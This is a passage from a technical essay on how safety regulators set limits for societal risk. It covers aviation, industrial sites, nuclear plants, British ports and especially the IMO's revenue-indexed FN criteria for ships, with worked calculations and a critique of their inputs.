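In 2003 EUROCONTROL adopted its aim of preventing any increase in accidents caused by air traffic management. Spouge and Skjong explain that EUROCONTROL was in effect treating the existing number of accidents as the most society would tolerate.

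The aim gets harder to meet as traffic grows, because encounters between pairs of planes increase with the square of the traffic. If traffic doubles, there are twice as many planes and each meets twice as many others, so encounters quadruple and the chance that one ends in a collision has to fall to a quarter. A European research consortium planning future air traffic control used the same reasoning. It expected traffic to triple by 2020, producing nine times as many encounters, and concluded that the chance of a collision per encounter had to fall to about a tenth.

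A continent-wide total is of little use to someone redesigning one part of the system, so EUROCONTROL also published a rate. Under it, air traffic management could directly contribute to at most 1.55 accidents per 100 million flight-hours. EUROCONTROL calculated the rate from past accidents, then reduced it in proportion to the traffic growth it expected by 2010 so that the total would stay fixed. If traffic grew more than forecast, the total could rise even though everyone complied with the rate.

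Road safety targets go further and ask for the total to fall. In 1973 Finland set out to halve its road deaths, and it did so by the end of the decade. It set the same goal in 1989 and met it again. A third target, set in 1997, was due in 2005, but after a poor start the government moved the date to 2010 and kept the roads open. A target like this helps a government decide how much effort to put into road safety, but it isn't a limit that a particular driver or carmaker can break.

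A fixed total can work as a limit only if someone controls the whole activity or divides the allowance among operators. If it is divided, it is unclear how much to give newcomers, who have no past accidents on which to base a share. If traffic grows faster than engineers can improve safety, the only way left to comply is to refuse flights, including some whose benefits far exceed their risks.

### A fixed FN line and the Schiphol case

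How far growth moves an activity toward an FN limit depends on the line's slope and on what grows. Suppose a chemical plant is at half of the Dutch limit of 0.001/N². If it doubles its storage tanks and so has twice as many accidents of every size, it reaches the limit. If the nearby town doubles in population instead, so that every accident kills twice as many people, the plant ends up at twice the limit, because an accident with double the deaths must be four times rarer. Under the British line of 0.1/N, either change would double the plant's risk relative to the limit.

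After a cargo plane crashed into blocks of flats in Amsterdam in 1992, the Dutch government looked into applying its risk limit for industrial sites to Schiphol airport. The airport's risk was more than ten times the limit. Compliance would have prevented an expansion that the government considered essential to the national economy, so the government declared the limit advisory.

Spouge and Skjong conclude that the line didn't apply and that the airport wasn't shown to be unacceptable. That seems right, since a limit for one kind of site can't settle what risk is reasonable at another with very different benefits. But the episode doesn't show that Schiphol's risk was acceptable either. The government let the airport's economic value override the limit after seeing the result. Under an indexed limit, it would have had to choose an exchange rate between value and risk in advance, when it would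 have been harder to tailor the rate to one airport.

Like Schiphol, the Øresund Link between Denmark and Sweden kept operating while above a fixed line. The bridge and tunnel exceeded their upper FN line from their opening in 2000, and their managers seem to have used the line to decide where to reduce risk. In Britain, HSE's limit for accidents that kill 50 or more people seems to have had little practical use. Spouge and colleagues found no widely accepted criteria for societal risk in any industry, and they recommend treating FN lines as guidelines. They also doubt that public concern about catastrophes should be built into a line, and would leave it to qualitative judgement.

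Some regulators keep the FN line but scale it to physical size. A method developed for German road tunnels raises the line in proportion to the tunnel's length. Austria's line rises with the square root of length, so a four-kilometre tunnel gets twice the allowance of a one-kilometre tunnel, while four separate one-kilometre tunnels get four times as much in total. In principle, splitting a tunnel would therefore increase the total allowance, though few engineers would split one for that reason.

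Flanders also sets a fixed ceiling, permitting no industrial accident that could kill more than 1,000 people. Hong Kong has the same ceiling but makes an exception for accidents expected less than once in a billion years. A fixed ceiling makes sense if some accidents are too large to recover from, because a city's supply of hospital beds doesn't grow in proportion to an activity's benefits.

### A comparison with other risks

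The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sets its safety goals for nuclear plants relative to the other risks people face. Its 1986 policy statement, *Safety Goals for the Operations of Nuclear Power Plants*, says that accidents at a plant should add no more than 0.1% to an average neighbour's risk of accidental death. It sets the same percentage for cancer deaths among people living in the area. Americans then had a risk of accidental death of about 5 in 10,000 a year, so a plant's accidents could add about 1 in 2 million a year.

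Building a second plant in another state doesn't change the risk to the first plant's neighbours, so the permitted national total can double, as it can under HSE's limits. Unlike HSE's limits, the NRC's limit moves with the baseline. If safer cars halved the risk of accidental death, the plant's limit would halve too, even though the plant and its electricity hadn't changed. The percentage makes a small risk easy to explain, but it has no particular connection to what the plant is worth.

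The NRC's qualitative goal for society as a whole comes closer to an indexed limit. Under this goal, the risks of nuclear power should be comparable to or lower than those of generating electricity by viable competing technologies. If a coal plant with twice the output causes about twice as many deaths, a nuclear plant with twice the output can have about twice the risk and still compare equally well. The allowed risk grows with the electricity supplied, whatever its price. The comparison is persuasive when the nuclear plant replaces a coal plant. If the nuclear plant meets new demand instead, people bear its risk on top of the coal risk, and the comparison no longer shows that anyone is safer.

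France has a similar rule for rail. Any new or modified system must be at least as safe overall as the existing one, or as other systems that provide comparable services. Spouge and Skjong read this as a way to prevent safety from getting worse, but point out that the result depends on which systems the regulator chooses for the comparison. A new tram, for example, would probably pass more easily if the regulator compared it with the city's oldest line than with a recent one.

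### The scrutiny line for British ports

The British port criteria combined fixed lines with one that rose with the size of the trade. According to HSE's *Risks from handling explosives in ports* (1995), ACDS, the committee on dangerous substances, chose the fixed lines in 1991. It started from Canvey Island, an industrial complex on the Thames whose risks had been judged just tolerable after public inquiries and a parliamentary debate. The committee drew its upper line through a frequency of 1 in 5,000 a year for accidents that kill 500 or more people, and set the lower line at frequencies a thousand times lower. At the lower line, the risk of death was too small to justify the cost of even a cursory study and a brief committee discussion.

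Canvey Island is a less exact benchmark than this suggests. HSE's 2001 limit is also based on it, but is 1 in 5,000 a year for accidents that kill 50 or more people. The ACDS line allows 1 in 500 a year for accidents of that size, so two limits based on the same site differ by a factor of ten.

ACDS placed the scrutiny line between its two fixed lines and scaled it to tonnage, at 0.032/N for every million tonnes of dangerous goods shipped in a year. The three lines divided risks into four bands. For accidents that kill ten or more people, the bands are as follows.

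| Band | Port shipping 300,000 tonnes a year | Port shipping 600,000 tonnes a year | Regulator's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intolerable | Above 1 in 100 a year | Above 1 in 100 a year | Require the port to reduce the risk |
| Possibly unjustifiable | 1 in 1,040 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 520 to 1 in 100 | Review the risks and benefits of the whole trade |
| ALARP | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,040 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 520 | Examine the costs and benefits of further safety measures |
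| Negligible | Below 1 in 100,000 | Below 1 in 100,000 | No further analysis |

A port that doubles its trade can therefore have twice the risk before the regulator asks whether the trade is worthwhile. The upper line, above which risk is intolerable, doesn't move, because it protects the community around the port. The scrutiny line meets it at about 3.1 million tonnes, and growth beyond that brings no extra allowance. ACDS set no such ceiling for the whole country, and saw no fundamental limit to the national total as long as the benefits were large and the risks weren't unduly concentrated on particular people or places.

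The committee applied the method to Britain's major ports and found every one below the scrutiny line, although four needed a more detailed analysis to establish this. Spouge and Skjong infer that economic incentives and the ALARP duty keep societal risk in proportion to value without a further criterion.

The ports show that the line would have changed no decisions at the time, but they are weaker evidence that nobody needs such a line. ACDS had scaled it from Canvey Island, where the risks were only just tolerable, so a port could pass simply by having less risk per tonne than that site. Several ports might have failed a stricter benchmark. The survey also doesn't show that incentives and ALARP kept the risks down, because it included no ports without them. An activity whose operators could leave others to pay for most of the damage would be a better test of whether incentives are enough.

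Still, the scrutiny line had little influence afterwards. When the committee returned to ports to study explosives, it compared six locations with the two fixed lines. Two had broadly acceptable risks, and the other four were in the lower part of the ALARP region. HSE warned that the Canvey criteria applied to a whole locality, while explosives were only one of the trades at each port. If every trade gets the full allowance, a port with several trades can pass the test for each one while its total risk exceeds the limit.

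London Underground also borrowed the committee's approach in the 1990s, with fixed scrutiny levels for local and national risks, but replaced it with HSE's individual limits in about 1999. One oil and gas company scales its FN lines to the value of its assets. Spouge and Skjong prefer asset value to tonnage or revenue because it is roughly proportional to earnings and fluctuates less with the market. But it would give a company that overpaid for a platform a looser limit than a competitor that built the same platform for less.

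### Matching the limit to the activity

A regulator can use several of these limits together, as ACDS did. Its ports had to meet individual limits and a fixed ceiling on local disasters, and the scaled line only determined when the trade needed closer review. This is the most defensible use of an indexed limit among these examples, because growth could delay a review but could not allow a port to exceed the ceiling.

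The table assumes that the regulator keeps the rule unchanged while the activity doubles.

| Type of limit | What it holds constant | What it lets grow | When it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per person (HSE) | The highest risk any one person may face | Total deaths, as more people are exposed | Whenever identifiable workers or neighbours are at risk, usually with a separate limit on the total |
| Per unit of activity (aviation, railways) | Failures or deaths per flight-hour or train-kilometre | Total deaths, in proportion to volume | The service has a natural physical unit, and accidents are common enough to estimate a rate |
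| Fixed total (EUROCONTROL) | Expected accidents across the whole system | Volume, but only as fast as risk per unit falls | One body controls the system, and society won't accept more accidents at any volume |
| Fixed FN line (Dutch industrial sites) | The permitted frequency of accidents of each size at one site | The national total, as the number of sites grows | Sites are similar in size and benefit, and a disaster would fall on one community |
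| Comparison with other risks (NRC, French railways) | The ratio to a background risk or to an existing technology | Total deaths, as plants or services multiply | A new technology replaces an older one that does the same job |
| Scaled to value or a proxy for it (British ports, shipping) | Permitted deaths per tonne or per dollar | Total deaths, in proportion to tonnage or value | Activities differ greatly in size or share no physical unit, and a fixed ceiling limits the worst accidents |

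## Deriving a value-indexed threshold: the shipping method

Shipping's criteria rise with money, whereas the British port line rose with tonnage. To draw a line on an FN graph, an analyst multiplies a ship's yearly revenue by a benchmark death rate from another industry and spreads the resulting deaths over accidents of different sizes. The analyst then sets one limit ten times above that line and another ten times below it. The ship's revenue is used only in the first step. The slope of the line and the factors of ten are separate choices, and they can change the limits by more than a sizeable error in the revenue would.

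### Norway's proposal

Det Norske Veritas (DNV), a Norwegian company that sets technical standards for ships, developed the method in a confidential 1999 study, *Economic Activity and Societal Risk Acceptance*. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency that regulates shipping, had recently begun to use Formal Safety Assessment (FSA), a five-step procedure for making rules. A team identifies the hazards, estimates the risks, lists ways to reduce them, compares the costs and benefits of each, and recommends a decision. Teams needed a standard for judging risks, but the IMO had none, so each team could pick its own.

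In May 1999 the IMO's Maritime Safety Committee invited papers on the subject. By its meeting a year later it had received one, Norway's MSC 72/16, which Rolf Skjong of DNV wrote with Monika Eknes. Skjong and Eknes published the method in a journal in 2002, where they also derived a limit for asteroids hitting the Earth "for the sake of discussion". Skjong explained the submission's reasoning in a chapter of *Design for Safety* (2003), the final report of SAFER EURORO, a European research network on ferry design.

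The committee agreed to use the term risk "evaluation" criteria instead of "acceptance" criteria, which was expected to make them easier for decision-makers to accept. All the teams studying bulk carriers seem to have adopted Norway's paper. A group working on large passenger ships had no agreed criteria, and SAFER EURORO says this caused much of the disagreement and frustration that followed.

### Measuring the ship's value

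The method assumes that what people pay for a service in an open market represents its importance to society. Gross national product (GNP) adds up such payments for a whole economy, so the method treats a ship's value as its contribution to GNP. Spouge and Skjong estimate that contribution from the ship's annual revenue.

Revenue overstates an activity's contribution to GNP. If a ferry earns $50 million and spends $15 million of that on fuel, the fuel supplier's revenue includes the same $15 million, but GNP includes it only once. This matters if the analyst divides deaths by GNP to get the benchmark and then multiplies the benchmark by revenue, as Norway's paper did to set its limits for crews. If every business in the country got an allowance this way, the allowances would add up to more deaths than the country actually had. The limits for passengers avoid the problem because they use revenue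 in both the benchmark and the multiplication.

Although Spouge and Skjong prefer asset value in principle, their formula for ships uses revenue. One likely reason is that the benchmark is deaths per dollar earned in a year, and a ship's price isn't a yearly figure. An asset-based limit would need a different benchmark, such as airline deaths per dollar of aircraft.

The method estimates a ship's annual revenue from its passenger numbers, using an average of $50,000 in ticket sales per passenger. A "passenger" here means a place aboard that is assumed to be full all year, so $50,000 is what a ferry takes in ticket sales for that place over a year of crossings, or about $137 a day. Spouge and Skjong estimated this figure, which excludes onboard sales, from the annual reports of companies that run car ferries in the Baltic, the North Sea, the English Channel and the Mediterranean.

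### Choosing the benchmark

The benchmark rate q has to come from another industry, because a rate taken from the ships would make the limit circular. Suppose a fleet of n ships has D deaths in a year and earns R dollars. Its own rate is D / R and its average ship earns R / n, so the average ship's limit is (D / R) × (R / n) = D / n. Revenue cancels out, leaving a limit equal to the average ship's existing number of deaths, so the limit would double if the fleet's deaths doubled.

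*Update on Risk Criteria for Crude Oil Tanker Fleet* (2023), a study from the University of Ljubljana, comes close to this. It recalculates the criteria every year from the tankers' own record, and finds that a persistently high number of accidents raises the accepted risk. It also applies the formula to oil spills, measured in tonnes. Its average spill limit for 2010 to 2020 is high mainly because of one tanker, the *Sanchi*, which lost 118,000 tonnes of natural-gas condensate in 2018. In each of the other years, tankers spilled between 1,000 and 8,000 tonnes in total.

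Norway's paper compared crew risk with work-related deaths across all sectors in Norway and the United States, and passenger risk with deaths on scheduled airlines. It chose airlines because they publish good statistics and have high safety standards. The choice of unit, including deaths per dollar, affects which industry looks safer. SAFER EURORO points out that ships compare badly with planes per passenger-kilometre but well per tonne-kilometre.

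The method uses the airlines' average death rate but does not account for how those deaths are distributed across accidents. In most plane accidents either everyone survives or everyone dies, while a ship can lose one person overboard, ten in a fire or hundreds in a capsize.

For their 2015 update, Spouge and Skjong divided the 414 deaths in aircraft accidents worldwide in 2012 by the airlines' revenue of $638 billion, less 12% for freight, which gives about 0.73 deaths per billion dollars. The original rate averaged five years of accidents, but the update uses only one. Spouge and Skjong consider 2012 representative, though they acknowledge that far fewer people died in 2013 and far more in 2014. A year with half as many deaths would have halved the limit for every ship, so a five-year average would have been a safer choice.

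### From revenue to expected deaths

A ferry with 1,000 passenger places earns 1,000 × $50,000, or $50 million a year. Multiplying this by 0.73 deaths per billion dollars gives an acceptable PLL of 0.0365 deaths a year, or about one death every 27 years. This is an acceptable average for ships of this type, and a later step sets the limits.

SAFER EURORO describes the result as a safety budget, in which society divides its total risk among activities according to their contribution to GNP. If an activity's risk is far from its share, that is a good reason to examine it more closely. An activity of little economic importance gets a small budget, and if it can't stay within that budget, society can end the activity as a last resort.

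### From expected deaths to an FN line

A PLL of 0.0365 is compatible with many FN lines. The ferry could lose one passenger every 27 years, or all 1,000 in a single disaster every 27,000 years. To get one line, the analyst has to choose a slope. The shipping method uses −1, the same slope as the British 0.1/N line. If F(1) is the yearly frequency of accidents that kill at least one person, the frequency of accidents that kill N or more is F(1) / N.

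The remaining task is to find the F(1) that makes the line add up to the right PLL. A boat with four people aboard shows how this works.

| Deaths (N) | Frequency of N or more deaths | Frequency of exactly N deaths | Frequency × deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | F(1) | F(1) / 2 | F(1) / 2 |
| 2 | F(1) / 2 | F(1) / 6 | F(1) / 3 |
| 3 | F(1) / 3 | F(1) / 12 | F(1) / 4 |
| 4 | F(1) / 4 | F(1) / 4 | F(1) |

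The frequency of exactly two deaths is the frequency of two or more minus the frequency of three or more, and the same subtraction works for one and three. Nobody is left to die in a larger accident than four, so the last row keeps its whole frequency. The final column adds up to F(1) × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4), which is the boat's PLL. For a ship with any number of people aboard, the sum runs up to that number, and therefore:

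F(1) = PLL / (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/number aboard)

For 1,000 people the sum is about 7.49. A close approximation is 0.577 plus the natural logarithm of one more than the number aboard, so the sum grows slowly and is only about 9.0 for 4,622 people. Spouge and Skjong count only passengers here, since adding the crew would hardly change the sum. The ferry's F(1) is 0.0365 / 7.49, or 0.0049 a year. They get 0.0047 because they round intermediate values, and then settle on 0.005.

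Norway's paper based the slope on earlier recommendations from British and Hong Kong authorities and the oil company Statoil, not on the ferry's value. With a slope of −2 and the same PLL, the limit would have allowed fatal accidents 4.5 times as often, but required accidents that killed all 1,000 people to be about 220 times rarer.

SAFER EURORO maintains that a slope of −1 is already averse to catastrophes, because accidents with a large N contribute little to the PLL, yet under the line these small contributions count as just as intolerable as the larger ones from small accidents. The contribution is small for any single large N, such as exactly 500 deaths, but the contributions from the roughly 900 values between 100 and 1,000 add up. If the ferry's accidents follow the line, those that kill 100 or more people cause 44% of the expected deaths, and those that kill everyone aboard cause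 13% by themselves. This is hard to reconcile with one of SAFER EURORO's example principles, that catastrophes should make up only a small portion of the total risk.

### Limits ten times above and below

The last step is to put an ALARP region around the line. Risk is intolerable above ten times the benchmark and negligible below a tenth of it. SAFER EURORO assumes these factors and cites other published FN criteria with regions of the same width in support. For the 1,000-passenger ferry, risk is intolerable above 0.05/N and negligible below 0.0005/N.

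| People killed | Intolerable if more frequent than | Negligible if less frequent than |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | Once in 20 years | Once in 2,000 years |
| 10 or more | Once in 200 years | Once in 20,000 years |
| 100 or more | Once in 2,000 years | Once in 200,000 years |
| 1,000 | Once in 20,000 years | Once in 2 million years |

The airline benchmark therefore marks the middle of the ALARP region. A ferry whose curve runs along the upper line has about ten times as many expected deaths per dollar as the airlines. A hundred such ferries would have about 37 expected deaths a year in total, compared with fewer than four at the benchmark. Describing the criteria as holding ships to the airlines' safety standard omits this factor of ten, which is larger than the change in the airline rate between the 1990s and 2012.

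Indexing puts the two ferries from the start at similar percentages of their limits. The 300-passenger ferry, which earns $10 million a year, has an upper limit of about 0.012/N, and the 3,000-passenger ferry, which earns $100 million, has one of about 0.085/N. At the point where each ferry's curve comes closest to its limit, the small ferry is at 10% of the limit and the large one is at 13%. Under HSE's limit for accidents that kill 50 or more people, they were at 5% and 55%.

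### Limits for other ships

Spouge and Skjong repeated the calculation for cruise ships and ferries of several sizes.

| Ship | Passengers | Intolerable above | Highest tolerable frequency of 100 or more deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small cruise ship | 270 | 0.016/N | Once in 6,250 years |
| Medium cruise ship | 2,700 | 0.12/N | Once in 830 years |
| Large cruise ship | 4,622 | 0.18/N | Once in 560 years |
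| Small ferry | 282 | 0.016/N | Once in 6,250 years |
| Medium ferry | 1,318 | 0.063/N | Once in 1,600 years |
| Large ferry | 1,875 | 0.082/N | Once in 1,220 years |

The negligible limits are a hundredth of the intolerable ones. The limits for cruise ships match an income of $50,000 per passenger place, so they appear to be based on ferry fares. If a cruise line earned twice that per place, a limit based on its own revenue would be twice as high.

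The large cruise ship has 17 times as many passengers as the small one and an allowance of expected deaths 17 times larger, but its line is only about 11 times higher. Part of its allowance goes to accidents that kill more people than the small ship carries, which leaves less for accidents of any given size.

Spouge and Skjong also suggest a simpler rule without the sum, in which the intolerable limit is 0.00005 × passengers / N. It gives the same 0.05/N for a ferry with 1,000 passengers but differs from the full formula at other sizes. The large cruise ship's limit becomes 0.23/N instead of 0.18/N, and the small one's becomes 0.0135/N instead of 0.016/N. If both ships' curves matched these limits, the large ship would have about 46% more expected deaths per passenger than the small one. A rule meant to be proportional therefore slightly favours owners who merge small ships into big ones.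 The simplification hardly seems worthwhile, since the full formula needs only one logarithm.

Spouge and colleagues list separate threshold lines for cargo ships alongside the original line for passenger ferries. SAFER EURORO gives the revenue figures on which the cargo-ship lines are based.

| Ship type | Yearly revenue | People counted | Intolerable above | Negligible below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
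| Dry cargo | $2.5 million | 20 crew | 0.01/N | 0.0001/N |
| Tanker | $5 million | 20 crew | 0.02/N | 0.0002/N |
| Passenger ferry | $16 million from tickets | 1,900 passengers | 0.1/N | 0.001/N |

A tanker earns twice as much as a dry cargo ship with the same number of crew, so its risk limit is twice as high. A sailor who moves from a grain ship to a tanker can therefore face twice the risk before it counts as intolerable, only because the tanker's owner can charge more.

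The cargo lines may also contain a mistake. The benchmark for crews was 1.5 deaths per billion pounds, or 0.9 per billion dollars, but the published lines fit a rate of 1.5 per billion dollars. With the converted rate, the tanker line would be about 0.0125/N and the dry cargo line about 0.006/N. The ferry line fits the converted airline rate, so somebody seems to have converted the currency for ferries but not for cargo ships. If that is right, the cargo lines are about 60% looser than they should be under the method.

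### Fixed limits for individuals

The individual risk limits stay at 1 in 1,000 a year for crew and 1 in 10,000 for passengers and people ashore, regardless of what a ship earns. SAFER EURORO justifies the stricter limit for passengers because they know less about the danger, have less control over it, and pay to be aboard, while the crew are paid. It also proposes targets ten times stricter for new ships. A ship may miss these targets, but this suggests that affordable safety measures are still available.

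One way to justify the crew limit is to compare it with the natural risk of death at the safest time of life, ages 4 to 15. When regulators adopted the limit, that risk was about 1 in 1,000 a year in wealthy countries. By 2003 it had fallen to 1 in 5,000 in some of them, but the limit hadn't changed. Fixed limits can therefore go out of date too, although this one didn't become looser.

Whether the fixed limits add any protection depends on how much the ship earns per person aboard. On the 1,000-passenger ferry they add very little. If its risk is ten times the benchmark and spread evenly over all places aboard, each place has a yearly risk of about 1 in 2,740. A passenger would have to spend 100 days a year aboard to reach 1 in 10,000. A crew member couldn't reach 1 in 1,000 even by living on the ship.

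The fixed individual limit matters more on a tanker. If a tanker's FN curve runs along the upper line for tankers, the ship has about 0.072 expected deaths a year among 20 crew, or 1 in 280 for each berth. Someone who spends half the year at sea would face a risk of about 1 in 560, well above the individual limit. The tanker would have to cut its risk nearly in half to meet that limit for its average crew member, even though it already meets the societal limit. For a dry cargo ship, the same calculation gives about 1 in 1,100, just inside the individual limit.

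A regulator who adopted the revenue formula without the individual risk limits would give the weakest protection to the crews with the most valuable cargo. Skjong and Eknes recognised this problem in offshore oil, but it arises even on an ordinary tanker.

### How the original limits came out

The original calculation for ferries used seven Norwegian ships from 1995 and 1996, with an average of 1,700 passengers and 132 crew.

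| Input or result | Crew | Passengers |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | All jobs in Norway and the US, 1992–97 | Airlines worldwide, 1990–94 |
| Deaths per billion dollars (q) | 0.9 | 5.1 |
| Revenue per ship | $45 million, from all sources | $14 million, from tickets |
| Acceptable deaths a year (PLL) | 0.041 | 0.071 |
| F(1) | 0.0073 | 0.0089 |

Norway's paper rounded both values of F(1) to 0.01, which produced an intolerable limit of 0.1/N. DNV had already recommended the same limit in a 1996 study of ferries. The agreement among the three results is weaker support for the limit than it appears, because it comes partly from rounding and the choice of revenue figures. Rounding the crew's value up to 0.01 loosened the crew's limit by more than a third. The airline rate was nearly six times the workplace rate, and the results came out close only because the analysts multiplied the airline rate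 by ticket sales and the workplace rate by the ship's whole revenue. If they had used ticket sales for both, the crew's limit would have been less than a third as high.

SAFER EURORO says the aim was to derive criteria transparently from available facts, but DNV's underlying study was confidential and Norway's paper left out some of the calculations. When Spouge and Skjong updated the criteria, they had to infer the number of people in the original calculations, even though Skjong had helped write Norway's paper.

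### Why the limit barely moved

In the 2015 update, Spouge and Skjong dropped the workplace benchmark and recalculated the limit from airlines alone.

| Input or result | Original | Update | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline deaths per billion dollars (q) | 5.1 | 0.73 | Down by a factor of 7 |
| Ferry revenue per passenger place | $8,200 | $50,000 | Up by a factor of 6 |
| Acceptable deaths a year per million places | 42 | 36.5 | Down by 13% |
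| Passengers on the example ship | 1,700 | 1,000 | Down by 41% |
| Intolerable above | 0.1/N | 0.05/N | Down by half |

The limit for the example ship halved mostly because the new example is a smaller ship and the original limit had been rounded up. For the same number of passengers, the acceptable number of deaths fell by only 13%. Airlines had one-seventh as many deaths per dollar as before, but almost none of that improvement was reflected in the ferry limit.

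Spouge and Skjong's figures show that revenue per passenger rose about sixfold, which largely cancelled out the stricter benchmark. Their text attributes this to "lower revenue per passenger", but only a rise could have had that effect. If revenue per passenger had fallen by half, the limit would have become about fourteen times stricter.

Some of the rise may reflect a change of sample, since the original figure came from seven Norwegian ships and the new one from companies across four seas. General inflation can explain only part of the rest, since American consumer prices rose by about three-quarters between 1990 and 2012. Ferries may also have improved in ways passengers were willing to pay for. In that case the crossings became more valuable, and the method's defenders could say that indexing is supposed to loosen the limit. But fares can rise for other reasons, such as higher fuel prices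 or the loss of a competitor, and the formula loosens the limit by the same amount.

The benchmark depends on prices as well. Since q is airline deaths divided by airline revenue, the acceptable number of deaths per ferry passenger can be rewritten as:

airline deaths per passenger × (ferry revenue per passenger / airline revenue per passenger)

The limit therefore tightens when flying gets safer, and loosens when ferries get more expensive relative to planes. The table applies this to the ferry with 1,000 places, assuming that the number of people travelling and the number killed on planes stay the same.

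| Change in prices | q | Ferry revenue | Acceptable deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73 | $50 million | 0.0365 |
| All prices double, and the regulator updates both figures | 0.365 | $100 million | 0.0365 |
| All prices double, and the regulator updates only ferry revenue | 0.73 | $100 million | 0.073 |
| Ferry fares double and air fares stay the same | 0.73 | $100 million | 0.073 |
| Air fares halve and ferry fares stay the same | 1.46 | $50 million | 0.073 |

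Inflation that affects all prices equally cancels out only if the regulator recalculates the benchmark and the revenue together. If the regulator leaves q unchanged for twenty years while revenue rises with prices, the limit gets looser every year without anyone deciding that it should. In the last row, a price war between airlines would double the number of deaths that society accepts on ferries, although neither kind of travel had become more dangerous or more useful.

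The shipping method uses an average income per passenger, so an owner who raises fares doesn't get a looser limit than a competitor with a similar ship. An industry-wide rise in fares still loosens the limit at the next update. Spouge and Skjong's simpler rule, 0.00005 × passengers / N, contains no prices. Until someone revises the constant, inflation and price wars can't affect the limit, but it also won't reflect improvements in airline safety.

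A regulator who wants to keep money in the formula can take two precautions. The first is to use benchmark and revenue figures from the same years, expressed in the same year's prices. This corrects for general inflation but not for changes in relative prices. The second is to publish the limit per passenger beside the limit per dollar. In the 2015 update, this would have shown the limit per passenger falling by 13% and the limit per dollar by 86%, so readers could have seen that higher revenue had offset most of the airlines' progress.

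## Using the threshold and testing whether it works

An error in a ship's estimated revenue can move its risk limits a long way without changing any decision about its safety. Suppose the FN curve of a ferry with 1,000 passengers is 0.005/N, in the middle of its ALARP region. Doubling the revenue estimate raises the intolerable limit from 0.05/N to 0.1/N and the negligible limit from 0.0005/N to 0.001/N, but the ferry is still between them. The estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of ten for the ferry to reach either limit. Within that range, the regulator's next step is still to look for safety measures that are worth their cost.

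### What the line decides at the IMO

A team doing a Formal Safety Assessment (FSA) estimates the risks of a ship type in the second of the five steps, and can then compare them with the threshold. Skjong (2015), in *Impact assessment compilation part 2*, points out that most other risk guidelines are for analysing a specific plant or system, while the IMO's are for justifying regulations. A result above the intolerable limit is therefore a reason to tighten the rules for that type of ship, and doesn't by itself stop any ship from sailing.

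Risk criteria became part of the FSA guidelines in 2007. The guidelines have treated most of shipping as lying in the ALARP region, so most decisions need a cost-effectiveness analysis. According to the guidelines, nobody has yet verified this for all ship types, and Germany and IACS's *Revisions to the FSA Guidelines* (2024) kept that caveat. (IACS is the International Association of Classification Societies, whose members set technical standards for ships.) The same document proposed that a study of a single kind of accident could look for cost-effective measures without an overall FN diagram, since such a study cannot produce one.

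That makes sense, because the line is an allowance for all of a ship's accidents. A team that compared fires alone with the whole allowance would nearly always find the risk acceptable. Two recent IMO studies are about fires: FIRESAFE covers the vehicle spaces of passenger ships, and CARGOSAFE covers the cargo areas of container ships. Under the proposal, studies like these could reach their recommendations without using a ship's revenue.

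The figures in the guidelines' cost criteria are also "provided for illustrative purposes only", in the wording that Germany and IACS reproduce, and each study should define the values it uses.

The IMO's safety and environment committees have since approved a third revision of the guidelines, so a new study should take its criteria from that text. IACS's *Proposals for increasing the visibility of Formal Safety Assessment at IMO* (2026) proposed no changes to the criteria but suggested a central archive for the studies, which were scattered across the records of many meetings. The IMO's staff had set one up by the time the safety committee met in May 2026, according to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session* (2026).

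### Gross and net cost of averting a fatality

In the ALARP region, the recommendations depend on two ratios from the FSA guidelines:

gross cost of averting a fatality (GCAF) = ΔC / ΔR

net cost of averting a fatality (NCAF) = (ΔC − ΔB) / ΔR

Here ΔC is the cost of a safety measure over the ship's life, ΔB is the money it saves, for example on repairs, and ΔR is the expected number of deaths it averts. The fire-suppression system in the earlier ferry example had a gross cost of $4.8 million per death averted. The analyst compares the ratio with a criterion, which is the same thing as the VPF.

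The table shows three measures for the 1,000-passenger ferry, with invented figures.

| Measure | Cost | Savings | Deaths averted | Gross cost per death averted | Net cost per death averted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electronic charts | $600,000 | $500,000 | 0.05 | $12 million | $2 million |
| Crew training | $100,000 | None | 0.02 | $5 million | $5 million |
| Extra bulkheads | $1.6 million | $100,000 | 0.2 | $8 million | $7.5 million |

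Under the guidelines' old criterion of $3 million, only the electronic charts pass, and only on net cost. The training also passes at about $7 million, the figure Spouge and Skjong calculated in 2015. All three measures pass at the $8.7 million proposed by Germany and IACS, who backed a Norwegian call for new criteria. Raising the criterion from $3 million to $8.7 million increases the deaths averted from 0.05 to 0.27 per ship. Doubling the ferry's revenue would not have changed any of these results.

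The $3 million figure, based on 1998 data, was still in the guidelines in 2024. The text that Germany and IACS put forward calls for yearly updates, either by about 5% or with a formula based on national income and life expectancy. At 5% a year, $3 million in 1998 becomes $6.9 million by 2015 and $8.4 million by 2019. The proposed $8.7 million is based on 2019 data, so two decades of missed updates account for most of the apparent jump.

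Analysts also have to match the criterion to the harms they count. The full figure covers deaths together with the injuries that usually accompany them. If analysts count only deaths, the criterion is half as large, or $4.35 million under the proposal. Adding a separate value for injuries to the full figure would count the injuries twice.

Germany and IACS recommend trying gross cost first. If a measure passes, the analyst doesn't need to estimate its savings, which would add uncertainty. Their document also warns that analysts could promote a favoured measure by crediting it with more savings than its rivals. Lowering the electronic charts' estimated repair savings to $200,000 would raise their net cost from $2 million to $8 million per death averted.

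The ratios are better for deciding whether a measure passes than for ranking measures. Suppose two measures each save the owner $100,000 more than they cost, and one averts 0.01 deaths while the other averts 0.1. Their net costs per death averted are −$10 million and −$1 million. An analyst who ranks by the lowest ratio would put the first measure ahead, although the second saves the same money and ten times as many lives. Germany and IACS note that the method favours measures with little effect on risk, and ask analysts to look at the size of the risk reduction as well.

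### Evans and Verlander's objection

*Formal Safety Assessment*, a 2012 review of the procedure of the same name, traces some of the procedure's deficiencies to analysts who applied it incorrectly and others to the method itself. FN limits have a flaw that careful application cannot remove, which Andrew Evans and Neville Verlander described in 1997. Evans and Høj (2023) summarise the argument in *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*.

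To test a ship against an FN limit, an analyst divides the curve by the limit at every accident size and keeps the largest ratio. The ship fails if that ratio is above 1. The rest of the curve doesn't affect the result, however far below the limit it is. Evans and Verlander call this a minimax rule, because using it to choose between designs means picking the one whose largest ratio is smallest.

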